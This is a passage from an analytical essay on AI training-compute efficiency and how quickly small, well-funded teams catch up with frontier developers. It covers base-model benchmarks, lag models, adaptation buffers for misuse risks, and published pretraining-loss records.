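"One researcher" also understates the expertise behind the project. Mirendil's chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led the Google DeepMind team that developed the math model Minerva, and later co-led an Anthropic team that aimed to build an AI scientist. Harsh Mehta, a co-founder, started Anthropic's effort to automate AI research and development. Another member of the founding group worked on Grok at xAI. People who leave a large developer take with them a sense of which ideas work, and their employer may have used a great deal of compute to learn this. A researcher without such colleagues might not get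 the same result from the same agents.

According to 杨, Mirendil expects compute, data and researchers' judgment to become the main constraints once agents make specialist labor less scarce. This is close to the scale view. If agents can replace staff, a developer with more chips can also run more agents and test more of their ideas. Mirendil-Base shows that a small team can train a competitive open-style coding model, but it is weaker evidence that such a team can overtake companies with a hundred times its compute.

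### From a base model to a finished one

Magic and Mirendil both began by reporting how well base models predict text. Users judge finished models by what they can do, and two models that predict text equally well can end up with very different abilities.

Magic gave both of its new models brief reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private competition problems, harder than those on AIME, a well-known American math contest. The cheaper model solved 31%. The finished version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, even though its base model was no better than Magic's cheaper model at predicting worked math solutions. Nemotron's base model was roughly level with DeepSeek's on most of Magic's tests and much better at predicting the math solutions, but the finished Nemotron solved only 27% of the problems. Magic suspects that Nvidia's later training was weaker.

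These scores are partly encouraging for small teams. Magic's larger model solved 72%, more than DeepSeek V4 Pro or xAI's Grok 4.6, though its rivals had presumably used orders of magnitude more compute for reinforcement learning. Its score was still rising. The larger model's loss on math solutions was only 9% lower than the smaller model's, yet it solved more than twice as many problems. Longer reinforcement learning may explain some of that difference. But if better pretraining makes later training so much more productive, Magic's efficiency could matter more than the differences in loss suggest.

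The leading closed models were still far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved every problem and Claude 5.1 solved 98%. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can't measure how large their lead is, since they might also solve much harder problems.

Mirendil has some evidence on longer tasks from Fern, a coding and research model it made by training Mirendil-Base further. Fern accepts up to 10 million tokens at a time, enough to hold several days of an agent's work, and scores 44.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. In August, Ornith (2026), another developer, listed scores of 46.2% for GLM-5.2, 54.4% for a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash and 59.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test conditions may have differed, so a two-point gap means little. Fern seems to be about as good as GLM-5.2 but well behind Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since superseded.

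Few outsiders have been able to try either company's models on their own work. Magic has not yet released its model, and in mid-November Mirendil still listed access to Fern as "coming soon", according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026).

### How far ahead the closed models may be

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish their base models, so Magic and Mirendil could compare their own only with open-weight ones. The best open-weight models score far below the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index, so matching DeepSeek's base model doesn't put a team at the frontier.

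Magic makes one indirect comparison with a closed model. It estimates that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as the open-weight Kimi K2. On private code, Magic's methods were 31 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, which would make them about nine times as efficient as Meta's.

If a leading developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP at Muse Spark's efficiency, Magic would need about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. That would cost about $26 million at the same price per FLOP as Magic's $4 million run, and many start-ups could raise that much. This is a better argument for small teams than Magic's match with DeepSeek, because it suggests that Magic could afford to compete with much larger companies at pretraining.

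The estimate could easily be wrong. It assumes that the leaders are no more efficient than Meta, which is not among them, and nobody outside those companies knows how efficient they are. Magic's advantage might also shrink on general text or at a scale it has not tried. Magic would also have to pay for reinforcement learning, of which it has done only a little so far. Magic says its next tasks include learning to train agents on long assignments, where it is hard to tell which of an agent's many actions led to success.

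### Small teams with large budgets

Mirendil has been well funded from the start. It had already raised a $200 million seed round and disclosed a further investment from Nvidia when it introduced itself in June 2026. It spent less than $10 million on Mirendil-Base, under 5% of the seed money. On November 12, three weeks after announcing the model, it raised another $1 billion, for a total of $1.2 billion, not counting Nvidia's investment. The Wall Street Journal reported a valuation of $5 billion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

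Mirendil still calls itself a small team, and by headcount it may remain one for years. It now looks a lot like the hypothetical Larkspur, and its new $1 billion would buy the same small fraction of OpenAI's fleet. It also depends on large companies for its hardware, with a multi-year agreement to use Google's own AI chips and Nvidia hardware through Google Cloud. Google also invested in its latest round.

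If other start-ups follow the same path, a team that gets close to the frontier will probably have few staff but a lot of money. When a team can train good models cheaply, investors have good reason to fund it, and it has good reason to accept. A more efficient method makes each additional chip more valuable, so a developer that needs less compute for a given model may still want as much as it can get.

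Magic plans to keep scaling up, so it isn't a clear exception, even though a little-known company could afford a $4 million training run like Magic's. When Magic explains why it had to find a more efficient method, it writes that it doesn't have 100,000 chips "yet".

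## The case that small teams follow and the lag is what matters

Magic's half-million-dollar model matched a base model that DeepSeek had already built with about sixty times the compute. Neither model was at the frontier, so this was a small team following cheaply. Some researchers expect this pattern to continue. They think the developers with the most compute will keep leading, but small teams will eventually be able to do whatever the leaders can do today. If they are right, regulators need to know how long small teams take to follow and whether anyone makes good use of that time.

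### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) first made this argument about compute. It adapted the argument from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which reasoned the same way about training data.

The starting point is the falling cost of training. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. In 2021 it cost $5. Chips had become cheaper for a given speed, and better algorithms needed fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends:

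performance = algorithms(hardware(dollars))

The hardware function converts dollars into operations, and the algorithms function converts operations into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, for large developers as well as small ones (the performance effect).

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". After one round of efficiency gains, the large developer can. After a second round the company can too, and after a third so can the individual, but by then the large developer is far past X. If X is dangerous, the large developer encounters the danger before the others do.

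The simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that developers can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions later in the paper, and relaxing each one greatly changes the lag.

### A worked example of the lag

Suppose a large developer has 100 times as much compute as a small one, efficiency rises fourfold a year, and neither developer buys more chips. The large developer reaches some capability today. The small one's effective compute will be 4 times its present level after a year, 16 times after two and 64 times after three. It reaches 100 times, and so the same capability, after about 3.3 years. In general:

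lag in years = log(compute gap) / log(yearly efficiency gain)

| Yearly efficiency gain | 10x compute gap | 100x compute gap | 1,000x compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 4x | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 10x | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

These numbers are invented, though *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes a combined rate for chips and algorithms that is close to fourfold. The lag is not very sensitive to the compute gap, since widening the gap from 100x to 1,000x makes the lag only 50% longer.

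If the large developer also doubles its compute every year, the small developer can still match today's capability in 3.3 years. But when the large developer reaches a new capability three years from now, it will have 800 times the small developer's compute, and the small developer will then need 4.8 years to follow. Spending more lets large developers lengthen the lag for new capabilities, but not for those they have already reached. A small developer can shorten the lag by raising money, since ten times the compute would cut its 3.3 years to 1.7.

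The estimated lag also depends on which measure of compute is used, and the right measure is unclear. Larkspur's 70-fold disadvantage to OpenAI in total chips implies a lag of about three years at the fourfold annual rate. If Larkspur already knew the leaders' methods, its disadvantage in a single training run would be less than fourfold, which implies a lag of under a year.

Followers also learn from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing a rival's, with less to absorb as the gap closes. In an illustrative case, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up. A follower with the same lag but as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months. A measured lag therefore doesn't show how fast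 a follower could advance alone.

Finally, a team can skip most of the training if a large developer publishes its weights or someone steals them. The team's lag then depends on how soon the weights become available, and hardly at all on its own compute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, while the table implies a lag of several years for a small team. Access to large developers' weights helps explain the difference.

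### Using the lag to prepare

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They want governments to require these developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Governments could then use the "critical period" before a capability spreads to prepare defenses. They might hire leading developers to find software flaws, or require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of work adaptation, meaning that it reduces the expected harm from a capability once it has spread to a given extent.

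Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the period an "adaptation buffer". She argues against people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips and locking down weights. She agrees with them about the danger but thinks the policy would fail, because the compute needed for a fixed capability keeps falling. She compares this to a world where nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first governments could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective each year.

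Toner would use the buffer for broad preparations, many of which don't involve AI. Her examples include helping power and water companies rework their cybersecurity, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers them as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private for a while, which delays when a capability becomes widely available. They can also forecast capabilities earlier, for example by running trials of how much a model helps novices with biological work. When OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, she took this to mean that the buffer for that capability had already begun. With good forecasting, the time to prepare can be longer than the capability lag.

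Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. AI might advance so fast that several threats arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave little or no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control.

### Finding the danger and announcing it

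The argument depends on large developers looking for dangerous capabilities and telling others about them. Anthropic did so on April 7, 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through a program called Project Glasswing. It also warned that others would soon have similar capabilities. Pilz and colleagues recommended almost exactly this sequence.

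Other cases may go less well. Pilz and colleagues themselves warn that without rigorous testing, a dangerous capability may become apparent only after many people have the model. A developer could also use a dangerous model internally for months without telling anyone. Government reviews focused on releases miss this risk, according to an article on the legal site Lawfare. If a developer has a seven-month lead and takes three months to test its model and announce the result, defenders get only four months. Large developers may have no head start on specialized models such as biological design tools, because these may need so little compute.

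*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before adversaries obtain the capability elsewhere and before its public release.

### When an efficiency gain doesn't spread

If a small team discovers a better method and keeps it secret, it can follow much sooner than the table shows. A private tenfold gain would cut the 3.3-year lag to 1.7 years. A hundredfold gain would eliminate the lag, leaving no time to prepare, and a larger gain would put the small team ahead. With its 48-fold advantage over DeepSeek on private code, Magic would be about six months behind a leader that had 100 times its compute and DeepSeek's efficiency. The real leaders are probably more efficient than DeepSeek, so Magic would probably be further behind than this.

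Such secrets may be hard to keep. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a few lines of code or a short conversation can give one away. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies have few important secrets, since open-weight models aren't far behind despite less compute and worse data. But Mertens and colleagues think methods may spread more slowly than people assume. If large developers hold most of the secrets, the lag gets longer, and so does the buffer it provides. The argument is at risk mainly if a small team holds a secret that gives it a very large advantage.

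Some gains also don't help small developers much even after publication. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the progress in pretraining depends on scale, so developers with more compute benefit more. In the worked example, if new methods bring the large developer a fourfold gain each year but only a twofold gain at the small developer's scale, the small developer needs 6.6 years to reach today's capability instead of 3.3. Small developers may also struggle to discover these methods, because the benefits can look modest in small experiments.

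This pattern may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers or AI systems limited to a fixed amount of compute might find algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) examines whether efficiency gains depend on scale, but its data were insufficient to tell.

### Whether defenses improve in time

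Cybersecurity has already provided a test. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, has matched Mythos at hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Defenders therefore had months to prepare, with mixed results.

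More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert saw little public evidence of harm and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical software flaws followed, which some people called Black October. Lambert still largely holds his view but says he is nervous about it, and concedes that "fine" may understate the turbulence and expense ahead.

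Even when defenders find a flaw first, publishing the fix can reveal it to attackers before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, which cost roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website.

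Many defenders are also slow, so a lag that is long enough for a large software company may be much too short for a school. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack in which one person used a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, to exploit two flaws in print-management software that had been public for four days. The attacker compromised 395 organizations in 48 countries, and half of the organizations were schools.

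Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, is more optimistic because he thinks defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. He therefore wants frontier models to be widely available, with monitoring, so that more defenders can use them. This conflicts with Toner's support for keeping new models private at first, which lengthens the buffer but lets fewer people use the best model to prepare. Chatham House expects cyber defense to take years to catch up (*In the face of growing AI cyber threats*, 2026). If so, a lag of six or seven months is too short under either policy.

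Defending against biological threats looks harder still. New vaccines and stockpiles take a long time to prepare, and a better model may not help enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

### If performance reaches a ceiling

Small teams catch up with large developers on tasks where performance reaches a ceiling. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and more compute has made little difference since. The basic argument, that large developers are always ahead because there is always something better to build, does not hold for such tasks.

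Gundlach and colleagues argue that this could happen to language models in general. They compare a developer that spends $1,000 on each training run forever with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. After t years, the difference between their pretraining losses is

A × (3.9^t × C)^−0.155 − A × (14^t × C)^−0.155

Here A is a constant and C is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start. The 3.9 is the yearly gain from better chips and algorithms, which both developers share, and the 14 also includes the larger developer's growing budget. The difference peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks toward zero, even though the gap in spending keeps growing.

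But AI systems with similar loss can differ greatly in ability, as Magic's math results suggest. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model applies when AI systems train with reinforcement learning or on synthetic data they generate themselves, since they can gain skills this way that aren't in human text.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether followers catch up depends on how one measures performance. They eventually do on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100%, but not on most measures without one. The paper estimates that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute, so a developer with a constant 100-fold compute advantage has a model that makes roughly half as many mistakes. If the small developer's model fails 10% of the time, the large developer's fails about 5% of the time. Years later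 the rates might be 1% and 0.5%. The difference in scores has almost disappeared, but the large developer's model can still complete tasks about twice as long before it makes a mistake.

For some dangers, only the absolute capability of the small developer's model matters. A model that can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists. In a contest between attackers and defenders, the leaders' remaining advantage may still be valuable. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders whose models are near a performance ceiling could run many more copies of them, which would help them search more software for flaws but might do little against a pathogen with no treatment.

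## How much compute the frontier needs and how fast the need falls

A small team has to pay for a training run whether it hopes to lead or to follow, and until recently outsiders could only guess how big the leaders' runs were. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said some of the models took considerably less and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

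A run of that size is cheap for a large developer. At the Commission's 50% utilization, an Nvidia H100 performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the run costs about $112 million. Anthropic spends about ninety times as much on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter.

Kaplan thinks training runs may not need to grow much further. He writes that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could conceivably stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His position conflicts less with the scale view than it first appears to, because the final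 run was always a small part of a large developer's compute.

### What the disclosure leaves open

Anthropic said "most" without specifying which models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, so the strongest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public information about hardware and prices, commented on backslashN's post that he reads Anthropic's statement as consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably stayed below. He uses a figure of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.

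These are an outsider's guesses, and the disclosure had just shown that such guesses tend to be too high. Nesov had believed the early Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. He now thinks 25,000 is more likely, which is the amount Larkspur owns.

Nesov expects the next step to be much bigger. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model, and he guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would cost $1.7 billion at $2 per chip-hour, and Larkspur's chips would need almost four years to do it. So a well-funded small team may be able to train this year's frontier models but not next year's.

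The totals may also leave out the compute used to train larger models that helped train these ones. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 by distillation. If it did, and if Anthropic didn't count Mythos 5's training, then Opus 4.8 took less compute partly because Anthropic had already used more to train Mythos 5. A newcomer without a similar model to distill from would need more compute to get the same result.

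McCandlish also says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their figures. If he is right, other developers need more than 10^26 FLOP to build a comparable model. Anthropic had a reason to publicize the number, because it wants regulators to adopt a lower compute threshold, but doing so also gave its competitors information that laboratories normally keep secret.

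### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The rate at which compute needs fall is harder to measure than the compute used in a single training run, because researchers first have to decide when two models are equally capable.

In the simplest test, researchers train models of several sizes with an old method and a new one, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Magic measured its own recipe this way. Loss changes smoothly, so even small runs give usable results, but the comparison doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining.

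About half of the progress in open-weight reasoning models came without an improvement in base-model loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the capability of models with the same base-model loss rose 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to closed models.

Comparing models at equal benchmark scores does capture the effects of later training. The "Secret Sauce" study measured its 8,000-fold fall this way. But any one benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. A test that separated 2023 models may be useless for 2026 models if they all score close to 100%. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, without improving much else.

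Researchers can get around the narrow range by fitting many benchmarks to a common scale. The best-known estimate of the yearly fall in training compute comes from such a scale.

### The sixfold estimate

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted this equation to them:

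score = S-curve(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model gets one number for capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks, much as chess ratings rank players who have never met.

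The next step relates capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the team used three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a family came from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is therefore

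e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

In other words, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The weakest part of the estimate is k, which describes how capability rises with compute. If more compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress, so their estimated effect is larger. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family implies that the compute needed falls fourfold each year, while the Llama 3.1 family implies a twentyfold fall. The full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. The central estimate of sixfold is based on twelve models from one company.

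Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. On that measure, the compute needed fell about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. This may be the better figure for small teams, since a successful small team is likely to be unusually efficient before it is unusually capable.

On the same scale, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, so better methods supplied a little over half of the gain. "Secret Sauce" found a smaller share, with compute explaining most of the progress at the frontier. Its main analysis left out reasoning models, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Reasoning models also seem to have sped up progress. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which uses the same method, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning. An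 average over several years may therefore understate the current rate, and the sixfold estimate includes no models from 2026.

People sometimes quote a faster figure. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year. This is the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. It falls when chips get cheaper, when the software for serving models improves, and when competition reduces profit margins. A developer can also lower it by training a small model on far more text than usual, which raises the cost of training but makes each answer cheaper. The thirteenfold figure is therefore useful for predicting who will be able to afford a capability that someone else has built, but of little use for predicting who will be able to build it.

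### Why the gains are smaller in small training runs

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025) is the main evidence that it often doesn't.

An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT took a small modern model, removed or replaced its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements were worth less than a factor of two. They also overlapped, so together they delivered a factor of only 7.9, compared with 21.7 when the separate gains were multiplied. When the team added published estimates for innovations they couldn't test, the total was still less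 than 100.

Scale explains most of the missing gain. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read text in order and carry forward a running summary. Transformers, which replaced them, can relate each token directly to every earlier one. The team trained both kinds at a range of sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy loss target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The team then extrapolated both trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical budget in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer.

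The other large gain came from a change in how developers divided their compute. Early guidance favored making models bigger over training them on more text. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper showed that the two should grow together, which by the team's calculation was worth a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Because these factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, and adding the Chinchilla correction brings the total to 88%. In a run of only 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, all the progress since 2012 may amount to no more than a factor of 20.

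The estimate of 352 needs caution because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the results across several orders of magnitude. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, also points out that the experiments covered six innovations when the field has produced more than 40, and lists many from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that the team never tried. This is a fair objection to applying the result to recent progress. The team's own account stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning training, and they ran no experiments on training data, which may matter a great deal. The objection is weaker against their explanation of the earlier decade, when those newer innovations didn't yet exist.

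*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how scale-dependent methods favor large developers. Mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. If two developers working at those scales both adopt it, the gap in their effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6, even if their hardware stays the same.

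But the "small" scales in these experiments are far below what a start-up can pay for. An H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about twenty seconds. Even the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would cost only about $15,000 at $2 an hour, and Magic's cheaper model took twelve times as much. So the paper gives good reason to think that hobbyists and many university groups miss most of the benefit of new methods, but it doesn't show that a company with a few million dollars does. That depends on whether the savings keep growing between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, and nobody has published the experiments that would settle this.

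### How much the choice of measurement matters

Davidson asks how much scale-dependent methods distort the efficiency figures that AI companies calculate for themselves. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the company calculates that its 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

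This figure includes a benefit that came from the larger run. To remove it, the company could train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain is a factor of 2.5.

The two answers are close because the company's compute only tripled in between. They could be far apart over a period in which compute grows a thousandfold, so estimates that cover a whole decade are the most vulnerable to this distortion. Davidson guesses that the distortion in companies' figures is small because they compare their methods every few months. He would like them to publish the numbers so that others can check.

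Davidson asks whether AI research could accelerate itself on a fixed stock of chips. The company in his example scaled its new methods down only threefold, but a small team may work with a hundredth of the leader's compute. An efficiency gain that a large developer measures on its own models could therefore overstate what the small team would get from the same methods, and by more than the difference between 3.3 and 2.5.

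### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

The sixfold estimate comes from a period that ended in 2025. The best public evidence for 2026 is the pretraining loss OpenAI and Anthropic have measured on their own models.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports how well each of the company's base models predicts code from its codebase that the model had not seen in training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It then barely moved for almost three years. In 2026 it dropped quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

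METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the record two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes a fit of two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR's range for the speedup is wide, roughly four to ten times.

This is surprising because scaling laws imply that each further drop in loss takes more compute than the last. OpenAI's effective compute must have grown much faster than before, unless the measurement is wrong. The growth could have come from better methods or from bigger training runs, and the loss figures alone don't show which. Better methods would help small teams once they spread, but bigger runs wouldn't.

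gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new chips all at once. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. If gw is right, the steep line is a company catching up with where it should have been, and it won't continue for long.

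The measurement has problems too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little unseen code to test on, and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how it splits text into tokens, which may have shifted the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

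Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in reply, has a gentler slope. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.279 in February 2025, Mythos Preview 0.250 in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 0.237 later in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.02 a year up to April 2026 and by no more than about 0.03 a year after that. The two companies used different text, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but the released Claude models show no comparably sharp bend. This somewhat supports gw's view that the bend is specific to OpenAI's history. However, an unreleased Claude model from November reached 0.225, and counting it would put Anthropic's pace since April at about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate.

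The Claude figures are also some evidence of how much methods improved during 2026. Opus 5.5 has a lower loss than the first Fable 5 (0.243 against 0.250), although Nesov believes it is the smaller model. He infers that Anthropic had found new methods by then and estimates that they roughly tripled effective compute. On that estimate, if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic could now match it with about 10^26.

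Loss is an imperfect guide to what finished models can do. Anthropic scored OpenAI's models on its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and 机器之心 gives the results alongside OpenAI's losses:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

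Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss stayed almost the same, so measuring progress by loss alone would miss almost all of this gain. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

In 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen much faster than before, but capability indexes haven't sped up to match. On December 5, METR offered the hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the mismatch, it would be a mistake to assume that the sevenfold acceleration in loss applies to anything regulators care about, or to replace the sixfold estimate with a much higher one.

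### From 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP

Suppose that some capability needs 10^26 FLOP today. After t years, the compute it needs is

10^26 / (yearly efficiency gain)^t

If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the training run needs about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two, and 10^24 after about 2.6. At $2 per chip-hour, its price falls from $112 million to $19 million after one year, $3.1 million after two, and $1.1 million after about 2.6. The table repeats the calculation with other rates.

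| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the rate comes from | Compute after one year | Cost after one year | Time until 10^24 FLOP, or $1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | Gundlach's team, 2012–2023 | 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP | $53 million | 6.2 years |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $19 million | 2.6 years |
| 9x | Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $12 million | 2.1 years |
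| 20x | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $5.6 million | 1.5 years |

The rate of decline matters far more than the starting point or the price. If the capability needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP today, as Nesov supposes for Fable 5, the sixfold decline to 10^24 takes about seven months longer. The $2 price is probably low, since DeepSeek chose it in 2024 and rents have risen in 2026. Magic's reported costs imply about twice as much per operation. But at the sixfold rate, doubling the price delays reaching any given cost by less than five months. A 2.1-fold rate instead of a sixfold one delays reaching 10^24 FLOP by more than three and a half years.

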